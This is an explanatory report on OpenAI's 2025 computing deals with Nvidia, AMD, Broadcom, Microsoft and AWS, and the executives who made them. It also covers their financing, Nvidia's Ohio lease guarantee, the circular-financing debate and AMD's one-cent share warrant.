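# OpenAI's 2025 chip and cloud compute deals and the executives behind them

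## How much computing power did OpenAI set out to buy, and who did the buying?

Between September 22 and November 3, 2025, OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, announced agreements for computing power with three chip companies (Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom) and two cloud providers (Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, or AWS). These came on top of Stargate, the data-center program that OpenAI had announced with Oracle, SoftBank and others in January 2025. The company needs the capacity to train new AI models and to run finished ones for its customers.

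By early November, OpenAI had committed about $1.4 trillion to some 30 gigawatts of capacity while taking in only about $13 billion a year, as Goldman reported in *Meet the power broker of the AI age* (2025). The headline numbers combined commitments of very different strength, from full contracts to a few signed pages about what two companies hoped to agree later.

### Gigawatts and contracts

A gigawatt is a billion watts of electrical power, roughly what 750,000 American homes use. The AI industry measures its purchases in gigawatts because chips vary so much by maker and year that a chip count means little. Builders must also secure power before any chip can run, so power determines the size of a site.

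The gigawatt is an imperfect unit of computing power because it measures electricity used rather than calculations done. A gigawatt of 2028 chips should do far more work than a gigawatt of 2025 chips. Companies also measure it at different points. Some count all the power a data center draws, while others count only the power that reaches the computers, in IT-gigawatts. If cooling and other site loads take a fifth of the power, a 10-gigawatt campus holds 8 IT-gigawatts of machines.

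OpenAI's deals were not all equally binding. OpenAI (2025) announced the Nvidia partnership as a letter of intent, a signed statement of what the parties plan to agree, which usually leaves them free to walk away from the main terms. Verdict reported that OpenAI signed a term sheet with Broadcom. A term sheet is a short outline of a deal's main terms, which lawyers later turn into a full contract. AMD (2025) called its own deal a definitive agreement, which is the full, binding contract, and Search Engine Journal's *Microsoft Locks In OpenAI Partnership Through 2032* used the same term for Microsoft's. Even a definitive agreement can make each stage depend on the one before, so the whole amount is not always certain.

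Under a cloud contract, the provider owns the chips and buildings, and the customer pays to use them over several years. The two cloud deals are therefore sized in dollars rather than in power capacity, as the chip deals are. The AWS deal is for $38 billion, according to OpenAI (2025), and the Microsoft deal is for an additional $250 billion of Azure cloud services, according to OpenAI.

| Partner | Announced | Size | Legal form | First delivery |
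|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | September 22, 2025 | 10 GW | Letter of intent | Second half of 2026 |
| AMD | October 6, 2025 | 6 GW | Definitive agreement | Second half of 2026 |
| Broadcom | October 13, 2025 | 10 GW | Term sheet | Second half of 2026 |
| Microsoft | October 28, 2025 | $250 billion | Definitive agreement | None stated |
| AWS | November 3, 2025 | $38 billion | Cloud contract | Immediate |

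### What the 26 gigawatts add up to

The three chip deals total 26 gigawatts (10 + 6 + 10), the same figure The Information gave when OpenAI (2025) announced the Broadcom deal. OpenAI executives estimated that a gigawatt of AI capacity costs around $50 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has now signed $1 trillion worth of AI infrastructure contracts*. At that price, the three deals would cost about $1.3 trillion. The company's wider total of $1.4 trillion for 30 gigawatts works out to nearly the same price, about $47 billion per gigawatt.

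Only AMD's 6 gigawatts, less than a quarter of the 26, had a definitive agreement behind them on the day of the announcement.

Adding together the chip deals, cloud contracts and data centers would count a lot of hardware more than once. For example, a gigawatt of Broadcom racks is first counted when OpenAI and Broadcom announce their deal. The plan was to install the racks in data centers belonging to OpenAI and its partners, so once OpenAI leases a campus for them, the same gigawatt is counted again in the campus announcement. If a cloud company buys the racks and rents them out, they are counted a third time, in the dollar value of the cloud contract.

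Several of the deals are hard to add up because they may cover the same chips. AWS is filling its contract with hundreds of thousands of Nvidia processors, according to TechCentral.ie's *AWS and OpenAI agree multi-year partnership worth $38bn* (2025), so one purchase involves both a cloud provider and a chipmaker that OpenAI had already announced as partners. In November 2026 the cloud company TensorWave agreed to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of AMD-powered capacity over six years, as Dina reported in *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (2026). Those chips may be part of AMD's 6 gigawatts or additional to them.

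The largest case is a campus lease that Deutscher (2026) described in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*. The lease alone is as big as the Nvidia or the Broadcom deal. A campus is land, buildings and power, and it could hold chips from any of the suppliers. Its size is also unsettled, because Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation*, gives OpenAI's Ohio project with SB Energy as 8 gigawatts rather than 10. The two figures could be consistent if one measures the whole site's power and the other only the computers' share.

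OpenAI's cloud deals with Microsoft ($250 billion) and Amazon ($38 billion) total $288 billion. Adding that to the $1.3 trillion could also count the cost of the same machines twice, because the estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt covers working capacity, whoever owns it.

### The four buyers

Four people did most of the buying. Sam Altman, the chief executive, set the goal. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and a cofounder, led the build-out. Sarah Friar ran finance, and Peter Hoeschele ran Stargate and reported to Brockman.

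The clearest evidence of who negotiated what concerns Brockman. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, told Goldman that partnerships like theirs normally grow in small stages, but Brockman wanted the full scale from the start. Su negotiated opposite him, so her account is stronger evidence of his role than his appearance beside her on television when the deal was announced. Hoeschele said that Altman lays out the vision and Brockman carries it out, working closely with Su and with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. Hoeschele is less detached than Su, because Brockman was his boss.

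A person close to OpenAI gave the Financial Times a similar account. According to a summary by LongPort, a brokerage's news service, Altman outlined the partnerships to Friar and Brockman, and their small team then designed the structure and governance of each one. It is less clear how much of the negotiating Friar did.

Brockman had been arguing for more computing power for years. He dates the first projections of $10 billion worth of hardware to 2017, when OpenAI was a small research laboratory. Hoeschele remembers asking, around 2022, how much computing power the company would really need, and says Brockman always argued for more.

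### Doing without advisers

The same October 2025 Financial Times report also drew attention for saying that the group had arranged about $1.5 trillion of agreements with very little help from outside bankers or lawyers. The Ukrainian news agency UNN went further in *OpenAI signed multi-year deals with Nvidia and Oracle for $1.5 trillion*, writing that OpenAI had not brought in the lawyers and specialists considered necessary for deals of this size.

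That version is too strong, because outside lawyers helped with at least two of the five autumn deals. *OpenAI and Microsoft Reach Deal for Next Chapter of Landmark Partnership* (2025), from the American law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, names two of the firm's lawyers who advised on the Azure purchase. It also lists the AMD partnership, a 4.5-gigawatt Oracle contract and a Google Cloud deal among the firm's recent work for OpenAI. *Yes, Top Investment Bankers Are Worth Paying For* (Hughes, 2025) relays a milder version of the newspaper's account that fits the evidence better. It says OpenAI relied mainly on its own staff and shunned outside advisers in its chip-supply partnerships, though AMD is an exception even to this.

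There is a decent case for working this way. Hughes, who defends bankers' fees, grants that OpenAI wasn't doing traditional mergers, in which a banker values the target and brings in rival bidders. The hard questions in a chip purchase are which chip, how many and how soon, and the people who can answer them already work at OpenAI. A small team is also quick, and OpenAI announced all three chip deals within 22 days.

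The objections concern money and what happens when plans go wrong. Analysts complained that the announcements lacked detailed financial terms, and they objected to circular financing, in which a supplier funds a customer that then buys the supplier's products. LongPort paraphrased OpenAI's attitude as securing the chips first and refining the finance and the law later. An outside adviser is useful partly for insisting that the financial and legal terms be worked out before the chips are secured.

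Later events slightly support the critics. By February 2026 the Nvidia plan had fallen through in its original form, while the AMD deal, which Sullivan & Cromwell had worked on, had a full contract from the first day. Two cases can't show that advisers made the difference, however, and a loose document can also suit a buyer who is unsure how much it will need.

### Who runs computing now

Altman, Brockman and Friar were still in their posts in late 2026. Hoeschele had left for Meta that April with two colleagues, Shamez Hemani and Anuj Saharan, according to Bloomberg's *Former OpenAI Stargate Leaders Plan to Join Meta Platforms* (2026).

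By then Sachin Katti was running Stargate. He had joined OpenAI from Intel in late 2025 and took over the program in March 2026. He went on to oversee the Ohio project and a $30 billion site in Georgia, which Constantin calls the first that OpenAI designed and led itself. In August Chris Malone, the head of data centers, left after 17 months. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues*, OpenAI had already moved him from reporting to Brockman to reporting to Katti, and had divided his job among Uday Ruddarraju (the data-center team), Brent Mayo (construction and delivery) and Spas Lazarov (engineering).

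Then Katti resigned too. His last day was November 15, 2026, and he planned to stay on as an adviser. *Sachin Katti leaving OpenAI “to build something new”* (Kumar, 2026) quotes his farewell post, in which he wrote that the company had "secured double-digit gigawatts of new compute capacity" in the past year. The post gave no figure for how much of that capacity was running.

Ruddarraju now heads both compute and infrastructure and is the third person to lead the build-out in 2026. He ran infrastructure at Elon Musk's company xAI until July 2025 and became OpenAI's chief technology officer for compute a year later. His background is in engineering, and he told Bloomberg that he would have to spend more time on the commercial side. Apart from Brockman, most of the people now carrying out the 2025 agreements did not make them.

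### The targets and the money to meet them

In early October 2025, before the Broadcom deal, OpenAI's agreements covered more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity at a cost of nearly $1 trillion. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told the Financial Times that OpenAI was "in no position to make any of these commitments". By the end of the month the total had reached 30 gigawatts and $1.4 trillion.

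OpenAI would spend that money over eight years, according to *OpenAI partners amass $100bn debt pile to fund its ambitions*, a Financial Times article in The Irish Times. Spread evenly, it comes to $175 billion a year, more than 13 times the company's 2025 revenue of about $13 billion. OpenAI preferred to cite annualized revenue, the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve. It expected that figure to be $20 billion at the end of 2025, and the yearly spending would still be nearly nine times as much.

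Altman's long-term goals were even larger. In September 2025 he wrote of a factory that could produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week, and he told staff that he wanted 250 gigawatts by 2033. At the 2025 price of $50 billion per gigawatt, 250 gigawatts would cost $12.5 trillion. Axios' *What to know about OpenAI's new deal with Microsoft* (2025) reported an eventual aim of adding $1 trillion of capacity a year. That would buy 20 gigawatts a year at the 2025 price, so adding a gigawatt a week on the same budget would require the price to fall to about $20 billion per gigawatt. These were aspirations that no supplier had signed up to.

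OpenAI planned to pay for the computing power largely by having others borrow. A senior OpenAI executive described the strategy to the Financial Times as using "other people's balance sheets". Its partners were on course to owe almost $100 billion in loans tied to OpenAI, while the company had little debt and had not drawn on its $4 billion credit line.

At a Wall Street Journal conference on November 5, 2025, Friar suggested that the government might provide a "backstop" for the financing of AI chips. Under such a guarantee, taxpayers would cover lenders' losses if a borrower failed, so lenders would charge less. Within hours, she wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had muddied her point. Altman said the next day that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers.

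OpenAI's main answer to doubters is that computing power pays for itself. The company told the Financial Times that a shortage of computing power was the biggest single limit on its growth. Brockman said that ten times the compute might not bring quite ten times the revenue, but would come close. Altman was blunter when an investor pressed him on the point that autumn. He offered to find a buyer for the investor's shares, then said OpenAI was taking "a forward bet" on steep growth, as quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why OpenAI’s Trillion-Dollar Compute Web Blurs the Lines Between Procurement and Investment*.

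Friar published supporting figures in January 2026. OpenAI's computing capacity had grown from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Its annualized revenue had grown at nearly the same rate, from $2 billion to $6 billion to more than $20 billion. Either could have driven the other, because better models bring in customers and serving more customers requires more computers.

The same figures also suggest that the margin was thin. Revenue of $20 billion on 1.9 gigawatts is roughly $10.5 billion per gigawatt per year. A gigawatt that costs $50 billion and lasts five years (a rough guess, since buildings outlive chips) costs $10 billion a year before staff and electricity. For the investment to pay off, each gigawatt has to earn much more than it did in 2025, or cost less.

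In February 2026 OpenAI cut its spending target from $1.4 trillion over eight years to about $600 billion until 2030. The Financial Times article published in The Irish Times as *OpenAI secures up to €93bn in record funding deal* (2026) linked the cut to the end of the Nvidia plan. If spread evenly, the old target would have come to $875 billion over five years, which would make the cut about 30 percent, compared with almost 60 percent when the different time spans are ignored.

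OpenAI did not lower its target for computing capacity. In April it told investors that it planned to have 30 gigawatts by 2030, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI*. That same month, The Information reported that Friar had concerns about whether the company could support its server commitments, as noted in its *OpenAI Stargate Leaders Depart in Latest Shakeup to Data Center Strategy*. The spending forecast still rose, to $665 billion and then, by September, to roughly $750 billion through 2030. Compute Forecast's *OpenAI's Chris Malone Departs as Data Center Strategy Shifts* describes the same fall and rise, though some outlets still reported $600 billion in October.

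Thirty gigawatts for $750 billion is $25 billion per gigawatt, half of what OpenAI's executives had estimated. Renting probably explains much of the difference. A tenant pays over the life of a lease, so much of the bill for capacity that opens in 2029 comes due after 2030. In the meantime, the landlord or the cloud company carries the cost.

Revenue grew quickly over the same months, reaching $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $10 billion in the third, as Dina reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). OpenAI told investors that its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September. If that pace holds through December, revenue for the year will be about $35 billion, ahead of the $30 billion the company forecast in February. Planned spending of $150 billion a year would then be three times annualized revenue, compared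 with almost nine times a year earlier.

OpenAI is not close to covering even its present costs. It spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter, down from $2.50 in the second, but its adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion because the business had grown. Growth may also have stalled. *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026), which does not name its source, reports that annualized revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November and that the quarter was running nearly 20 percent below internal projections.

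## What did Nvidia promise in September 2025, and what replaced it?

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, announced on September 22, 2025 that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which planned to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. The two companies had signed only a non-binding letter of intent. By February 2026 they had abandoned the central terms of that plan, and reports described a simpler purchase of $30 billion in OpenAI shares. In August Nvidia gave a guarantee tied to OpenAI's lease on a very large data center campus in Ohio.

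### The terms of the letter

OpenAI's announcement gave few terms. OpenAI would build data centers for millions of Nvidia's graphics processors, and Nvidia would invest "progressively as each gigawatt is deployed". The first gigawatt was due in the second half of 2026 on Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next hardware generation. Nvidia would be a "preferred" partner, which left OpenAI free to buy from others. The companies expected to settle the details "in the coming weeks".

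People close to the talks told CNBC that Nvidia would invest in OpenAI in ten installments of $10 billion each (*Altman, Huang and the last-minute negotiations*, reposted by Newsio, 2025). The first would come within a month or so of a final contract, at a $500 billion valuation. The other nine would follow as new capacity came online, each at OpenAI's valuation at the time.

At a $500 billion valuation, the first $10 billion installment would have bought about 2 percent of OpenAI. If the valuation had doubled, the same amount would have bought about 1 percent, so existing shareholders would have given up less of the company as it grew.

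Suppose OpenAI has just brought a gigawatt online at the $50 billion its executives estimated. Nvidia would then pay a later installment of $10 billion, a fifth of the cost, in exchange for new OpenAI shares. OpenAI and its partners would have to raise the other $40 billion, much of it by borrowing, and they would need it early because builders need to be paid long before a gigawatt is running.

Most of the $50 billion would go to Nvidia. Futurum's *NVIDIA’s Credit Support Buys Exclusivity at OpenAI’s Ohio Data Center* uses figures Nvidia published in 2026 to estimate that each gigawatt would require $35 billion to $47 billion of Nvidia products. OpenAI planned to lease the chips, so Nvidia would receive this money over several years. If OpenAI spent the whole $10 billion installment on the lease, Nvidia would eventually get that money back and still own the shares. In effect, OpenAI would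 have paid for 21 to 29 percent of the hardware with its own stock.

### Altman and Huang

The talks had stalled before the summer of 2025, and a news story helped restart them. On June 27, The Information reported that OpenAI had begun renting Google's AI chips to run ChatGPT. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called Sam Altman to ask whether it was true and signaled that he was willing to resume talks, according to a Wall Street Journal account summarized in TelecomLive's *‘Google news’ that reportedly made Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang call OpenAI CEO*. If that account is right, OpenAI's interest in a rival's chips strengthened its bargaining position. In a response quoted by Wccftech, Nvidia said it does not require the companies it invests in to use its technology.

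Altman and Huang then negotiated the agreement themselves, without bankers, partly online and partly one-to-one in London, San Francisco and Washington. Both joined President Trump's state visit to Britain the week before the signing, so Trump knew of the agreement days in advance. Microsoft, OpenAI's main shareholder and cloud provider, heard of it only the day before.

Altman and Huang were still changing the contract near the end and finished hours before Altman flew to Texas to present OpenAI's next building plans. Greg Brockman's role is less clear. He supplied a quotation for the announcement, and Peter Hoeschele described him as working closely with Huang, but Newsio names only Altman and Huang as negotiators. OpenAI's infrastructure team was in Tokyo at the time, discussing finance and manufacturing with SoftBank.

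Nvidia's market value rose by about $170 billion after the announcement, before the companies had signed a full contract. The increase was larger than the maximum Nvidia might have invested in OpenAI.

### How the plan lapsed

Nvidia and OpenAI did not reach a final agreement in the weeks that followed. In a November 2025 filing, Nvidia gave investors no assurance that they would. On December 2, Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, confirmed at an investor conference that the deal still wasn't final (Roytburg, 2025, *Nvidia CFO admits the $100 billion OpenAI megadeal 'still' isn't signed*).

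By late January 2026 the talks had stalled again. Huang had privately played down the chance of completing the original deal, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The $100 Billion Megadeal Between OpenAI and Nvidia Is on Ice*. The newspaper's sources also said Huang disliked OpenAI's approach to business and worried about the competition it faced from Alphabet and Anthropic.

Huang told journalists in Taiwan that the reports of his unhappiness were "nonsense". He said Nvidia still planned a "huge" investment, but that the $100 billion was "never a commitment" (Fortune, 2026). The announcement's wording is consistent with this last claim, since it said only that Nvidia "intends to invest" up to that sum. However, it also quoted Huang on "deploying 10 gigawatts" without a similar qualification.

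Nvidia would instead buy $30 billion in OpenAI shares, according to reports in February. The deal had no deployment milestones, so OpenAI would not have to bring a gigawatt online to receive the money, and Nvidia was not promising further installments. The purchase was part of a record funding round of up to €93 billion (about $110 billion). NeoFeed, a Brazilian business news site, linked SoftBank, Amazon, Microsoft and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX to the same round.

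Nvidia's accounts suggest that it did not pay the $30 billion all at once. In its quarterly report to July 26, 2026, Nvidia recorded $31 billion of net additions to its stakes in private companies over six months, with only $17.9 billion in the first three. That $17.9 billion cannot include the whole OpenAI purchase unless Nvidia sold other large stakes in the same three months. Nvidia also still had $25 billion of equity investments to make in AI model makers and other companies, and expected to pay $18 billion of that by the end of January 2027. These totals don't separate OpenAI from the other companies, so they don't confirm that the purchase closed or show how much remains unpaid.

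OpenAI still planned to use Nvidia's chips after the letter lapsed. In August 2026, Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* put OpenAI's "existing and planned commitments" at about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia hardware through 2030. That is more than the letter's 10 gigawatts, but it includes planned commitments, so OpenAI may not yet have contracted for all of it.

The first Vera Rubin gigawatt was probably not running by late October 2026. Nvidia began production shipments only after July 26. By October 25, it had sold $20 billion of Vera Rubin hardware to all its customers, according to Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. At $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt, that is enough for roughly 0.4 to 0.6 gigawatts, even if OpenAI had received every rack. Racks also take time to install and test after delivery. The target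 deadline is the end of December, but neither company appears to have announced that the gigawatt is complete.

### The Ohio campus

The August deal is for the PORTS-Pike Technology Campus in Pike County, southern Ohio, on and around the site of a former uranium enrichment plant. SB Energy, a developer owned by SoftBank, will build, own and operate the data centers. OpenAI will rent about 8 IT-gigawatts for 20 years and will start paying only as finished capacity becomes available, according to OpenAI (2026).

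SoftBank and SB Energy plan to build at least 10 gigawatts of new power generation, which Nvidia (2026) equates to 8 IT-gigawatts of computing. The two reported sizes of the campus are therefore consistent.

Nvidia will supply the computers, and its quarterly report describes this right as exclusive for the site, with limited exceptions. *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal account in which the exclusivity covers only the first half. In exchange, Nvidia is supporting the financing of the first 4.25 IT-gigawatts, with an option to support the remaining 3.75. It is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy. OpenAI and SoftBank invested $1 billion some months earlier, so SB Energy's shareholders include both its tenant, OpenAI, and OpenAI's chip supplier, Nvidia.

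SB Energy needs the support because it has to borrow against OpenAI's promise to pay rent. Lenders usually want a tenant with steady profits and a good credit rating, and OpenAI is still losing money. Nvidia acknowledges the problem, writing that many leading AI companies are growing faster than their balance sheets and credit histories can support.

The lease and guarantee are signed, but financing for the campus was not in place when the companies announced them. People with knowledge of the matter told Reuters that SB Energy would first decide how much equity to raise, perhaps by selling shares to the public, and then add loans and possibly bonds (Rooprai and Bautzer, 2026, *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*).

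The first 800 megawatts are due in 2028 and will come largely over existing power lines. The rest requires new power plants and transmission lines, and construction is expected to last until 2032. OpenAI says the project also depends on permits and environmental reviews.

This time, Goldman Sachs and JP Morgan advised SB Energy, and Morgan Stanley advised Nvidia. Nvidia's announcement lists no adviser for OpenAI.

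### When Nvidia would have to pay

Nvidia's promise is a residual value guarantee, which means it pays the difference if an asset is worth less than a set amount. With a similar guarantee on a car lease, if the driver stopped paying, the owner would lease the car to someone else or sell it, and the guarantor would cover any shortfall from an agreed value.

Each of the nine construction phases in Ohio has its own Nvidia guarantee, which generally takes effect only once SB Energy has finished that phase and OpenAI's lease on it has begun. After that, Nvidia owes money only if OpenAI stops paying or becomes insolvent. Even then, SB Energy must first try to find another tenant at the same price and, failing that, try to sell. Nvidia pays only the remaining shortfall, up to $105 billion across all nine phases.

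Suppose the guaranteed minimum for one phase is $12 billion, roughly an equal share of the cap across the nine phases. OpenAI defaults, and a replacement tenant brings in the equivalent of $9 billion. Nvidia pays SB Energy the remaining $3 billion, which OpenAI then owes Nvidia. Universal Asset Owners (2026) quotes this duty to reimburse from Nvidia's filing. It is a weak protection, since Nvidia would be collecting from a company that had just failed to pay its rent.

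Nvidia's exposure should shrink as OpenAI pays. The guarantees also end early if OpenAI gets a satisfactory credit rating, at which point lenders should be willing to rely on OpenAI alone.

Nvidia says its support covers "defined portions of lease and power payments" as well as a residual value. Dina's argument that Nvidia is backing the buildings and not OpenAI's rent therefore goes a little too far, though Nvidia has not promised to pay everything OpenAI owes.

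*OpenAI Seeks $250 Billion NVIDIA Guarantee For Ohio Data Center* (Lilly, 2026) reported that in July 2026 Nvidia was discussing a $250 billion lease guarantee for a $500 billion project. Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5 percent during the day when the news came out, according to Fortune (2026). By August 14 the guarantee was below $120 billion, and Nvidia would at first support only half of the campus. Nvidia had changed the terms to address investors' worries about its risk, according to the Wall Street Journal report summarized in The Next Web's *Nvidia halved its $250bn promise to OpenAI*.

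Much of the reduction came from the signed deal covering less of the site. For 8 IT-gigawatts, $250 billion is about $31 billion per gigawatt, compared with about $25 billion under the signed deal. If Nvidia exercised its option on the same terms, its total guarantee would be nearly $200 billion.

Nvidia alone decides whether to use the option, so OpenAI can't count on the extra support. New leadership will make that decision. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* that Nvidia announced Huang's resignation in November 2026 and that Kress became interim chief executive.

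### The charge of circular financing

The September plan quickly drew complaints of circular financing from critics including D.A. Davidson analyst Gil Luria. Fortune (2025) called it the largest example of Nvidia investing in, or lending to, companies that spend billions on its chips. Such deals can make demand look stronger than it is, because some of the money came from the seller. If the customer fails, the seller can lose both its investment and future orders.

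Huang presented the September investment as a way to align the two companies' incentives. Asked about the Ohio deal, Nvidia said, "No. OpenAI will pay the lease." Danni Hewson, head of financial analysis at the British investment platform AJ Bell, told Reuters that investors were right to worry, but that some circularity was inevitable in such a small field and the real test was whether the investments earned decent returns.

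The charge of circular financing fits the letter of intent best. Nvidia would have released most of its money as OpenAI deployed Nvidia's systems, so each payment would have supported a sale. But ten gigawatts would have brought Nvidia some $350 billion to $470 billion in sales, several times its $100 billion investment, and most of that money would have had to come from OpenAI's customers, lenders and other investors. The plan lapsed before Nvidia paid any installments.

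The $30 billion share purchase is less closely tied to Nvidia's sales to OpenAI. OpenAI can spend the money on salaries or on a competitor's chips, and Nvidia gets no sale in return for a particular payment. Some of the cash will probably return to Nvidia anyway, because OpenAI buys so much from it. But $30 billion is only 5 percent of the roughly $600 billion of hardware that Nvidia hopes to sell OpenAI through 2030.

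Nvidia gives OpenAI no cash under the Ohio guarantee, so it is strictly right to reject the label "circular financing". But its answer about the lease doesn't address the more important question of whether the sale would happen without Nvidia's help. Nvidia itself says that companies like OpenAI often cannot secure such sites alone. Nvidia is lending its credit to make a site possible, which gives it a place to sell $150 billion to $200 billion of hardware with each new generation of chips. "Vendor support" would be a more accurate term, but the arrangement still raises the same doubt about how much demand would exist without the vendor.

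In August, Nvidia also announced plans with large financial institutions to raise over $500 billion for AI data centers. It presented the effort as an answer to the complaint that its deals are circular, saying the institutions would judge each project independently. But according to its quarterly report, Nvidia may guarantee part of the residual value of some projects, so the financing may not be fully independent of Nvidia.

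Nvidia could probably survive the worst case in Ohio, since it earned $118 billion in the six months to July 2026, more than the whole guarantee. Its loss would depend on why OpenAI had failed. If a competitor had taken OpenAI's customers, that competitor might want the campus, and Nvidia might pay little. If demand for AI had fallen everywhere, SB Energy would struggle to find another tenant while Nvidia's chip sales and its OpenAI shares were also losing value.

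## How do the AMD and Broadcom agreements work?

AMD, Nvidia's main rival in graphics processors, agreed on October 6, 2025 to supply OpenAI with 6 gigawatts of them, and gave it the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each. Nvidia, by contrast, had planned to buy shares in OpenAI. A week after the AMD deal, OpenAI announced that it was designing its own accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI models. Broadcom, which makes networking equipment and helps other companies develop chips, would help OpenAI deploy 10 gigawatts of them.

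By November 2026 OpenAI was running its first racks of the new AMD chips but hadn't yet earned any AMD shares. Broadcom expected to deliver most of its 10 gigawatts from 2027 onward.

### The AMD contract

OpenAI had already worked with AMD on the MI300X and MI350X chips. The new contract starts with 1 gigawatt of the next series, the MI450, and continues with later generations. AMD (2025) said installation of the first gigawatt would begin in the second half of 2026. It gave no date for the sixth gigawatt and no price. Jean Hu, AMD's chief financial officer, said only that the company expected "tens of billions of dollars in revenue".

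In the negotiations, Greg Brockman insisted on one large commitment instead of the usual stages, according to Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive. She told Goldman that his attitude was "Failure is not an option". Su had reason to be generous about Brockman, because she was promoting a deal that had just lifted AMD's shares by 24 percent in a day. But her account of his demand fits the contract, which specifies the full 6 gigawatts from the start.

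AMD was still somewhat cautious, as it hands over the shares in stages while OpenAI buys and installs the chips. International Business Times' *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion* (2026) describes the deal as covering "up to" 6 gigawatts, which suggests OpenAI may not have to buy the full amount. If OpenAI stops early, it loses the shares it hasn't yet earned. Neither company has announced any other penalty.

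### The one-cent shares

The right to buy the shares is a warrant, which lets its holder buy stock at a fixed price regardless of the market price. OpenAI can't use it until the shares vest, which happens in batches as certain conditions are met. The first batch vests with the first gigawatt, and further batches vest as purchases grow toward 6 gigawatts. AMD's share price must also reach a series of targets, rising to $600 for the last batch, and OpenAI must reach technical and commercial milestones that make large deployments possible.

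OpenAI must meet all of these conditions to earn a batch. If AMD's shares trade at $700 but OpenAI stops buying after 2 gigawatts, it keeps what it earned on those two and gets nothing more. If it buys all 6 gigawatts but the share price never reaches $600, it misses the last batch.

Buying all 160 million shares would cost OpenAI $1.6 million. Their market value depends on AMD's share price:

| Point in time | AMD share price | Value of 160 million shares |
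|---|---|---|
| Just before the announcement | About $165 | $26 billion |
| End of announcement day | About $204 | $33 billion |
| November 3, 2026 | About $484 | $77 billion |
| Final price target | $600 | $96 billion |

Once OpenAI owns AMD shares, it could sell them or borrow against them to help pay for chips. The warrant is in effect a volume discount that AMD gives in stock. A cash discount of the same size would have reduced AMD's revenue and used money it needs for research and manufacturing. The warrant costs AMD almost no cash, and it costs shareholders little if the orders don't come.

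The discount is hard to work out because the chip price is secret. AMD signed a similar deal with Meta in February 2026, also for up to 6 gigawatts and with a warrant for 160 million shares. Colliander (2026), in *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar*, cites a Reuters report that Meta could buy up to $60 billion of chips over five years. If OpenAI pays the same, its AMD shares would be worth more at $600 each than the chips it had to buy to earn them.

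That comparison is probably too harsh on AMD. Meta's figure of $60 billion for 6 gigawatts is $10 billion per gigawatt, while Futurum estimates that the equivalent Nvidia hardware costs at least $35 billion. The $60 billion may therefore cover only part of the 6 gigawatts. If AMD could charge $35 billion per gigawatt, OpenAI would pay it $210 billion. The shares would amount to a discount of about 13 percent at AMD's share price before the announcement and 46 percent at $600 a share.

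### What it costs AMD's shareholders

AMD will create new shares for OpenAI, so existing shareholders will own a smaller part of the company. AMD has about 1.64 billion shares. Adding 160 million would give OpenAI just under 9 percent of the enlarged total. Many reports put the stake at 10 percent, which is the new shares as a percentage of the existing ones alone.

Suppose AMD's stock reaches $600 and OpenAI has bought every share the agreement allows. AMD is then worth $1.08 trillion, divided among 1.8 billion shares. Without the new shares, the same company would be worth about $659 a share, so the new shares reduce the value of each existing share by about $59. Across the 1.64 billion existing shares, that comes to $96 billion, which is the amount OpenAI gains. A shareholder who bought at $165 would still have more than tripled their money.

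The existing shareholders come out ahead if the deal makes AMD at least 10 percent more valuable than it would otherwise have been. Investors thought it had done much more than that on the first day. AMD's stock rose 24 percent, even though buyers already knew about the extra shares. The rise added over $60 billion to AMD's market value, about twice what the warrant was worth at the new price.

That was only a guess about the future, and AMD might have done well anyway. Its shares had passed $600 by early October 2026, before OpenAI had earned any of them, according to Insider Monkey's *AMD Crossed $600, So Does Meta Get 160 Million AMD Shares*. Some of the growth behind that price had little to do with OpenAI's order. AMD also makes ordinary server processors, and its sales of those to cloud companies and other businesses more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026, according to Kovar's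 *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (2026). The share-price targets were supposed to ensure that OpenAI got its full reward only if AMD's shareholders gained too, but meeting them would not show whether OpenAI caused the gain.

The best argument for the warrant is that a large order from OpenAI persuaded other customers to take AMD's chips seriously. Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle were all running AMD's newest racks by November 2026. But Meta wanted a warrant too, and AMD agreed to invest in Anthropic. Bob O'Donnell, an analyst at Technalysis Research, told Reuters that such incentives explained some of the sales, but that pent-up demand for a serious alternative to Nvidia mattered more. If O'Donnell is right, AMD may have paid more than it needed to, at least to win later customers.

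If OpenAI and Meta fully exercised their warrants, they would together own about 16 percent of AMD. Other chipmakers have made similar offers. Colliander notes that Cerebras gave OpenAI warrants in return for a $20 billion commitment, and that Marvell gave Google the right to buy $12.2 billion of its shares.

AMD recorded its first charge for the two warrants, a non-cash $1.1 billion, in the third quarter of 2026. It revalues the warrants every quarter, mainly according to its share price, so the charge tends to grow when the price rises. The first charge was less than 1 percent of the value of all 320 million shares covered by the warrants, which were worth roughly $155 billion at the time. Hu told analysts to expect larger charges.

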